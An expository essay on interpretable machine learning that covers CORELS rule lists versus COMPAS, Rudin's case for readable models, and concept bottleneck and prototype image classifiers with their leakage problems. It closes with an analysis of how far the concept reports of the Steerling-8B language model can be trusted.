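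Suppose the best list found so far has R = 0.355, and two opening rules already misclassify 35 per cent of the cases. Any list that begins with those rules scores at least 0.35 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.36, so the program can discard all such lists without examining them. It also discards any list containing a rule that decides less than a fraction λ of the cases, and if the same conditions appear in several orders, it pursues only the most accurate one. Once no lists are left to examine, the best one found is provably the best possible. On the datasets tested, CORELS usually found this list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

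The proof applies only to errors on the training data and to lists built from those conditions, each of which combines at most two facts. It does not guarantee accuracy on new people or rule out a better model of another kind.

Angelino and colleagues tested accuracy on people whose records had not been used to build the rule lists, holding out each tenth of 6,907 records in turn. The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Neither is impressive, since 46 per cent of the people got a new charge and always predicting "no" would be right 54 per cent of the time. Eight other methods, including random forests, did about equally well.

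The tie with random forests is better evidence than the tie with COMPAS about whether complex models are more accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The tie with COMPAS shows that its secret formula and long survey added no accuracy on this data.

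Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. A likely reason is visible in the rule lists, which use age and prior offences. On average, black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can read the rules and argue about them, although that doesn't make the rules fair.

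The news organisation ProPublica had analysed COMPAS from outside by fitting a linear formula, with race as one of the inputs, to its scores. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, who co-wrote the CORELS paper, objects that this doesn't follow. If COMPAS scores vary with age along a curve, a linear formula can give weight to race to make up the difference, even if COMPAS never uses race. The refusal letter in the earlier loan example, which gave income as the reason, contains the same mistake.

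### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know when. This is a fair criticism of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete and still true. For example, "the model ignores income" may be exactly right, even though nobody could use it to reproduce the model's outputs.

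She also criticizes post-hoc explanations as incomplete. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look almost the same. The maps show which pixels matter, but not how the network gets from those pixels to a label.

Rudin also argues that opaque scores are hard to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to adjust for it themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it leaves out the current crime.

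Complicated scores also make clerical mistakes more likely. If each of 130 answers has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of surveys will contain at least one. Angelino and colleagues point out that officials in serious criminal cases have miscalculated even an open score with only nine factors.

Rudin argues that opaque models did not predict better than readable ones in the areas where she has worked. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, particularly when the data consists of meaningful measurements. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let her team find false assumptions and correct the data, which helped more than changing the algorithm. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which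 entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won a prize, and she reports that readable models were as accurate as opaque ones on the contest data.

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker version seems easier to defend, because it would be useful even where black boxes are better. Rudin expects resistance to both, because companies make money from secret formulas and readable models take more expertise and computing time to build.

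### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also offers a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist in many fields. Call the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set:

{f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy we are willing to accept. The name comes from the film Rashomon, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the data is limited, it can't rule out many of these models, so the set is large. A large set of models with varied predictions probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate closely, and that function would then belong to the set too.

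The Broward County results are consistent with this. Each held-out group had about 692 people, so the half-point gap in accuracy between the rule lists and COMPAS amounts to three or four people per group. The accuracy of the rule lists typically varied by 1.8 points from one group to another, so the data cannot show which model is more accurate.

The argument depends on the set of accurate models being large, and Rudin qualifies its key claims with "probably" and "often". It's most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on things that nobody recorded, as a future arrest surely does, because the missing information puts the same limit on every model's accuracy. Even where a simple, accurate model exists, finding it may be computationally hard.

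A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for the people being judged, because their predictions can depend on which model is chosen. CORELS was run on ten overlapping portions of the Broward County records. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, a typical rule list from seven of the portions predicts no new charge, while a typical list from the other three predicts one. Both lists are short, readable and about equally accurate. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense. The rules also don't show what causes crime, because an accurate description of a model isn't necessarily true of the world.

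### Where simple models fall behind

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Patrick Zschech and four colleagues compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional machine-learning models and found no strict trade-off between readability and performance, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In a later evaluation, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues describe the advantage of black-box models as "assumed". *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines perform as well as random forests and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. That comparison matters more than one with neural networks, because boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data.

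An additive model's accuracy depends on choosing a suitable additive structure, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) notes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

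An extreme example is a lamp with three switches that lights when an odd number of them are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, knowing the positions of any two still leaves a 50% chance that the lamp is lit. An additive model with only single-variable curves and pairwise terms could therefore do no better than guessing, while a small decision tree would be right every time. Medical and criminal records seem to contain few patterns this extreme, which may be why additive models do well on them.

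Images are harder to model this way. An additive model could have one curve for every pixel, but if the bird in a photograph moved slightly to the left, many of the inputs would change and the curves would be useless. Text has a similar problem, because the effect of "good" in a review depends on whether "not" comes before it, and sometimes on the whole paragraph. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech. She argues that developers can build a different kind of readable structure into image networks, so her general position doesn't depend on short lists or curves. But the evidence from pneumonia and reoffending comes from those lists and curves, so it doesn't apply to images or text.

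### Do readable models help the people who use them?

Researchers disagree on whether readability depends only on the model or also on the reader. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions of interpretability from 13 publications. Rudin's definition refers to constraints on the form of the model, while another allows a model to be interpretable to one person but not to someone else. If readability depends on the reader, a short formula isn't necessarily readable, and someone has to test it on people.

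*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers on how a model's presentation affects people's behaviour. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came mainly from the presentation.

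The first experiment had about 250 people in each group. Before seeing each of the model's predictions, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed more accurately than the other groups. The gap was 12 times its standard error, and a gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to arise by chance. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, with a gap of 0.7 standard errors. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

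The researchers tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't, by about three standard errors. Their estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the true price. A second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices gave similar results.

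One likely explanation is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model, by about 3.5 standard errors, when they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference when they did.

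A shorter formula may not help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment in which the number of features had no detectable effect on whether people could pick the more accurate of two models.

Supporters of readable models can reply that checking a model before it is used is a different task from using it case by case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point about their own work, noting that they could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and seen that it would overvalue bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia researchers likewise found the asthma problem by studying the model, not by watching doctors use its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula from everyday users until they ask for it, and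 warning them about unusual cases. Their participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so doctors or judges might respond differently.

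## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts or stored examples

A short formula over pixels can't classify photographs, but a network can turn the pixels into something more readable before classifying them. A concept bottleneck model predicts named properties, such as wing colour, and then predicts the label from them. A prototype network compares regions of the image with stored pieces of training photographs. In both designs, the concepts or examples shown to people are part of the computation, but experiments have found that they often don't mean what they appear to mean.

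### Predicting concepts before the label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides an image classifier into two parts. A network g turns the image x into a set of predicted concepts, and a smaller model f predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). A developer can turn any ordinary network into one of these models by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer.

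Training uses two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted concepts with people's labels, and the task loss L_Y compares the final prediction with the right answer. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the finished model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, including its mistakes.
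- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

One task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

| Training | Bird species correct | Knee grade error (lower is better) |
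|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 points on the birds and apparently not at all on the X-rays. The models also got about 97 per cent of the bird concepts right, but a high score is easy to get here because roughly nine in ten of the correct answers are "no". On F1, which gives no credit for a correct "no", they scored 0.92. Trying to read the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training gave an F1 of only 0.77.

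Concepts can also protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The joint model identified 52 per cent of the birds, compared with 37 per cent for the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training photographs showed that concept against many backgrounds.

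### Correcting a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and see whether the diagnosis changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts lowered the error on knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, probably because its f was trained on true concepts.

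Correcting the X-ray concepts slightly increased the error when joint training had given them too little weight (λ = 0.01). Corrections improved accuracy on the birds, but those results are optimistic. The original concept labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. The corrections used these same labels, so each one gave the model what is typical of the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

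### Information in the decimals

A predicted concept is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a photograph shows one of two equally common species, A and B, and both have black wings. A classifier that used only the true value of the concept "black wings" would be right half the time. But suppose the network gives "black wings" a probability p of 0.91 for every A and 0.97 for every B, and the label predictor computes the log-odds of B as 100 × (p − 0.94). That gives −3 for A and +3 for B, so the model picks the right species every time with about 95 per cent confidence.

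Its concept accuracy is also perfect, because both probabilities round to "yes". A user would see a model that recognises black wings and identifies the species from them. If the user correctly confirms the black wings by setting p to 1, the log-odds rise to +6 and the model classifies every bird as B, so its predictions get worse.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when the concept network was trained separately and never got the final labels. They trained one network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true concepts were useless for the task. The second network was still 69 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probability of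 "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the first network's boundary for that concept, and this distance carries some information about the digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck contained only two of them. Those two are enough to determine the label unless they disagree, in which case it depends on the third. A classifier with the true values of the two concepts therefore gets an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck got 0.999, because the values of its two concepts also carried information about the third fact. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed neuron for the missing fact, but the neuron did not reliably represent it. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can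 still share information.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, which means passing on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. In the two-species example, this would remove the leak and cut the accuracy from 100 per cent to 50. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured the cost on three sets of photographs:

| Model | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
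|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts (three models) | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Plain probabilities | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embeddings | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 73% | 77% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects, for 158 classes. A classifier that uses the true yes-or-no values of these concepts gets only about 12 per cent of the images right. The plain model predicts the concepts with 99 per cent accuracy and identifies 71 per cent of the images, so most of its success must come from information that the concept names don't convey. Someone who read its 40 concepts would learn little about how it chose between the classes.

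Even hard (yes-or-no) concepts can leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

Another remedy is to add a side channel of unnamed values, like the remainder in Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel makes it impossible to correct one concept cleanly, because the channel may also encode that concept.

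Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that the right training can solve this problem. He built a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. During training, he added a penalty for any wrong label the model gave when all the named concepts were set to their true values, which rewards the model for responding to corrections. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model limited to the 22 concepts, and improved when given corrections. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the concept-only model. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched.

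So a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections. This is weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and almost 26 points of accuracy come from unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts. The first point is fair, but the second seems wrong for hard concepts. A model restricted to them may be inaccurate, but the concepts it shows completely determine its answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, holding that extra information about the label can be useful if developers control it, but that information about one concept should never leak into another.

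Concept embeddings replace each concept's single number with a vector. A correction swaps one vector for another, so it can change the concept without erasing the extra information. This keeps accuracy high, as the table shows, but a vector can leak much more than a single number. Models with concept embeddings may be even less interpretable than plain ones, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

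A common leakage score, given in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), makes it possible to compare designs:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here I(ĉ; y) is the information the predicted concept gives about the label, I(c; y) is the information the true concept gives, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the two-species example, the true concept gives 0 bits and the predicted one gives the full 1 bit, so the score is 1. In a single training run of each design, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found average scores of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a model can get a very low leakage score even when its concepts play no part in the prediction.

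### Concepts from language models

Labelling every training image with dozens of concepts is expensive. Some newer methods use a language model to list relevant concepts, then replace human labels with scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase. Others find recurring patterns in a network's activity and name them afterwards. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and that specialised fields may lack a vision-language model suited to the subject.

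Cheaper concept labels don't prevent leakage, in which a model's predictions rely on information other than what the concepts mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for this in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. If the predictions depend on the concepts' meaning, accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free model leaked strongly because its final layer could recover the class from the continuous concept scores.

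High accuracy isn't evidence that the generated concepts mean anything either. If an image encoder describes each picture with 512 numbers, scores along 512 random directions are generally enough to recover all of them, so a classifier that uses 512 meaningless "concepts" can be as accurate as one that uses the original numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this result and proposes spreading the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions. Each decision then uses only a few concepts, which makes it harder for random ones to work. Any gain in faithfulness comes from restrictions like this one, since using a language model to generate the concepts only saves labour.

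Alshami and colleagues tested five models that need no concept labels. The image regions that activated a given concept tended not to look very similar, especially when the objects were small. It is also unclear how to measure whether a discovered concept has a single meaning. The concepts seemed to mix several meanings when scored using a vision-language model's descriptions, but most seemed to have one meaning when scored by visual similarity. Alshami and colleagues prefer the visual score, which they designed, because it agrees with earlier studies of users.

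### Comparing images with stored parts

Rudin helped develop another readable design for images, one that needs no concept labels at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, called it ProtoPNet. It stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species, and each prototype is a vector that stands for a small region of a photograph, such as a head or a wing. The model classifies a new photograph in four steps:

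1. A standard image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model measures the distance d between each of these vectors and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The constant ε is tiny and keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest score among the 49 regions.
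4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

In one example, the photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head scores 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.891 to the total for that species. The other prototypes add their scores, and the woodpecker's total is the highest. The user sees each region of the photograph beside the stored picture it matched.

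During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest region in a real photograph of the same species, so the model computes with the region it displays. Chen and colleagues tried six underlying networks, and using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but users then have three times as many prototypes to read.

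### Similarity inside the network

The explanation "this looks like that" is useful only if regions with similar vectors also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that they may not. The researchers changed each pixel in test photographs by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had originally received. The predicted species was still correct. For two versions of the network, the researchers could move at least one of the top five matches to a different place in 99.5 and 93 per cent of the photographs they tried, respectively.

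That required deliberate tampering, but a second experiment used an ordinary flaw in data. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of half the species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. Accuracy was 80 to 82 per cent on test images with the same pattern of compression, but 45 to 50 per cent on test images without that compression. The networks relied on compression marks, while the explanations still showed matching heads and wings.

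Both problems have partial fixes. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the tampering's success rate to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy fell from 76 to 56 per cent in one network and from 80 to 59 in the other. Compressing random training images helped with much less loss of accuracy. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs returned to 76 to 78 per cent, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable.

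Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73 per cent of its correct predictions and 54 per cent of its wrong ones. In another task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2 per cent with the post-hoc method Grad-CAM. But participants accepted 67 per cent of the wrong predictions shown with Grad-CAM maps, so neither method was clearly better.

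*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this study asked people for fine-grained ratings of a vague quality without showing them the similarity scores that the model used. These complaints about the user study are reasonable, but they don't affect the compression experiment, which involved no human ratings.

Later work has also tried to make the list of matches more rigorous. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for a set of prototype–region pairs that is enough to guarantee the prediction, so that no match outside the set could change it. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to other prototype designs. This guarantee does not establish whether a match reflects a bird's head or a compression artifact.

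### Testing the name

If correcting a concept changes the output, the model uses that variable, though the variable's name may still be wrong. In the two-species example, the value of "black wings" completely determines the prediction, but its decimals encode the species. To test whether a variable matches its name, researchers have to change the named property in the image and check whether the variable changes with it.

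Alshami and colleagues ran such a test on six concept bottleneck models, using synthetic pictures in which one attribute of a bird had been swapped for another. On ordinary photographs, five of the six had got 95 or 96 per cent of the concepts right. On the altered birds, all six detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and they often failed to register that the old attribute had gone. The models had probably memorised a list of attributes for each species. If so, they in effect identify the species first and then output its usual attributes, which is the reverse of the intended order. Labels assigned by species, like those of Koh and colleagues, can't reveal this, because a model that outputs the usual attributes for each species will match them perfectly.

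Heatmaps for individual concepts suggest the same problem. On average, only 26 to 40 per cent of a bird concept's Grad-CAM map fell on the right part of the body, and on the Pascal-Part dataset the figure was 6 to 7 per cent. Guided Grad-CAM did better on birds, at 53 to 68 per cent, but it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test.

Prototypes have pictures instead of names, but a picture can be just as ambiguous as a name. A stored red wing might match because of its colour, its shape or both. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, suggests changing one property at a time, such as the colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. Having a vision-language model caption each prototype would be easier, but the review classes such captions as post-hoc explanations because they describe what the captioning model finds in the picture, not what the classifier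 responds to.

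## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to report its concepts

The bird classifiers chose among 200 species using about 100 concepts. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, on any subject, so a concept bottleneck for language needs many more concepts. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with such a bottleneck. It has 8 billion weights and more than 33,000 named concepts, and it can list how much each concept added to the logit of any token it writes. The arithmetic in these lists is exact, but it is harder to establish that the concepts are named correctly or that they account for much of the output.

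### Two earlier designs

The Backpack language model (2023) gives each word in its vocabulary several fixed vectors, called senses, for its different meanings. As Gao and colleagues explain in their survey, the transformer only decides how much weight each sense gets in the current context, and the weighted sum produces the output:

ℓ(y) = Σ αᵢ · (vᵢ · W(y))

Here vᵢ is a sense vector, αᵢ is its non-negative weight, and W(y) is the row of output weights for token y. The senses account for the whole logit, but they have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means.

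CB-LLM (2025) uses named concepts and a side channel for other information. During training, an adversarial penalty discourages the side channel from carrying information about the concepts. CB-LLM's developers had ChatGPT propose concepts for each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for a set of news articles. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs considered such lists far too narrow for a model that also has to write code and mathematics. Like CB-LLM, Steerling has named concepts and a side channel, and it adds up their contributions as a Backpack model does with its senses.

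### The five conditions

In their June 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair: a variable inside the model, and a card that describes it to people with a label, a sentence and some typical words. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces five properties:

1. Nativeness: the variables shown to people are part of the computation that produces the output.
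2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If Δℓ is the actual change in the output logit and Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a stated tolerance.
3. Validity: the model met this kind of edit during training, so its response is not a reaction to something unfamiliar.
4. Interpretation: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
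5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

A model can have nativeness, agreement and validity even if its cards are wrong. Madsen and colleagues give an example of leakage in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

### Atlas, the list of concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built a system called Atlas to make one from the training text:

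1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model from the company Mistral wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Atlas sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the others, and merged near-duplicates.
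3. A smaller network learned from 2.3 million chunks to predict which concepts apply to a piece of text. It then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, and the rest include about 80 tones, such as formal or sarcastic. Science makes up 38 per cent of the list and medicine 8 per cent.

The labels on the training data are noisy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Mistral model gave the smaller network's predictions an average score of 2.94, where 2 means that a concept is barely present and 3 means moderately present. Human raters scored the small samples they checked about 0.4 points higher. The labels also apply to whole chunks, so they don't show which words express the concept.

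Guide Labs tested the concept names with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw a list of words unusually common in text labelled with that concept, but not the label itself. They reported a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent and none in 17 per cent. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the word lists without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of other, similar concepts 2.72 or less.

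So people generally find the Atlas names reasonable. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling, and a good name for a group of texts may be a poor description of the variable that Steerling learned. Another test examines the model itself by finding the tokens whose logits a concept raises most and having the Mistral model rate how well they match the concept's card. In the final version, the average rating was 3.81, where 3 is a partial match and 4 is a good match with some noise. This test measures which words a concept promotes but not what activates it, so a "sports" variable that promotes only sporting words could still become active partly because of someone's gender.

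### Reports on input tokens

Steerling can report which input tokens mattered to a passage it has written, which concepts contributed to it, and which training texts are similar to it.

The input reports depend on an unusual training method. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling is a masked-diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, which are placeholders for missing text, and repeatedly fills in the position it can predict with the most confidence until the block is complete, then starts the next one. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text is masked, and the model is trained to restore them. It therefore learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had used this remedy when adapting finished models, and Guide Labs uses it from the start of training.

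The importance of token i can then be defined as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

If the logit for "Paris" is 9 after "The capital of France is" and 3 when a mask replaces "France", the importance of "France" is 6. Both kinds of input were common in the model's training.

Steerling uses integrated gradients, following a path from the mask's vector to the real token's vector. Madsen and colleagues say the path consists of states the model was trained on, but that seems true only of its two ends, because training never includes a vector partway between the mask and a real token such as "France". Masking the token and measuring the change would avoid this problem. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests the input reports.

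### Reports on concepts

The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. It takes the transformer's final vector h and gives each named concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ. Another 101,196 concepts have no names, and the model learns their activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ without labels. The layer then writes h as a sum:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

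The remainder ε is whatever the concepts miss. The output step is linear, so the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W(y)) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W(y)) + ε · W(y)

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once, which keeps the list short enough to read.

Suppose Steerling is completing "The judge granted the", with "injunction" and "request" as the main candidates. These numbers are invented:

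| Part of the logit | "injunction" | "request" |
|---|---|---|
| "Court orders", activation 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| "Formal tone", activation 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The logit for "injunction" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "request", which makes "injunction" about 2.7 times as likely. Removing "court orders" lowers the logit for "injunction" to 2.5 and the logit for "request" to 3.3, so "request" becomes about 2.2 times as likely as "injunction". The logit for "injunction" falls by 2.7, as predicted from the table. For edits like this one, the predicted and actual changes match exactly.

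But a concept can add a lot to the chosen token's logit without influencing the choice. If "formal tone" added 0.4 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, removing it would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Steerling ranks concepts by how much they add to the chosen token's logit, so "formal tone" could still rank high.

### The size and role of the remainder

The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. Shuffling all 33,732 labels would not change that. The sum equals h, the vector that went in, so if nobody edits a concept, deleting the concept layer and passing h straight to the output step would give the same output. The edit in the example depends on holding the remainder at 0.5. If the software recalculated the remainder after removing "court orders", it would rise to 3.2 and the logit would stay at 5.2. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*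 (Barbiero, 2026) also classifies Steerling as a residual model. Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

The case for nativeness therefore depends on how Guide Labs trained the model. Training randomly drops parts of the remainder, so the output step has to work with the concepts alone some of the time. It also penalises wrong concept predictions and any overlap between the named and unnamed parts. For much of training, the correct labels sometimes replace the model's own concept activations, which discourages leakage. In a smaller test model, phasing this replacement out early reduced the score for how well concepts matched their top tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6, but accuracy did not change, so ordinary benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage.

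Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder altogether. The smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent, so Guide Labs kept the remainder. It measures the concepts' share of a logit as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

For "injunction", this is (3.1 + 1.6) / 5.2, or about 0.90. Steerling's average was 0.876 before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.893 afterwards, so the remainder averaged 11 to 12 per cent.

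The score counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 to "injunction" and the unnamed ones 4.6, the score would be the same, but someone reading the names would learn almost nothing about why the model chose the word. The unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, so they could account for much of the output. The score also ignores signs. If the concepts contribute +4 and −3 and the remainder contributes +1, the score is 0.875, even though the remainder is half of the final logit of 2.

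People can try to name the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some for British spelling, typographic errors and the word "you" in six languages. These names are post-hoc explanations, so they need the same checks as any others.

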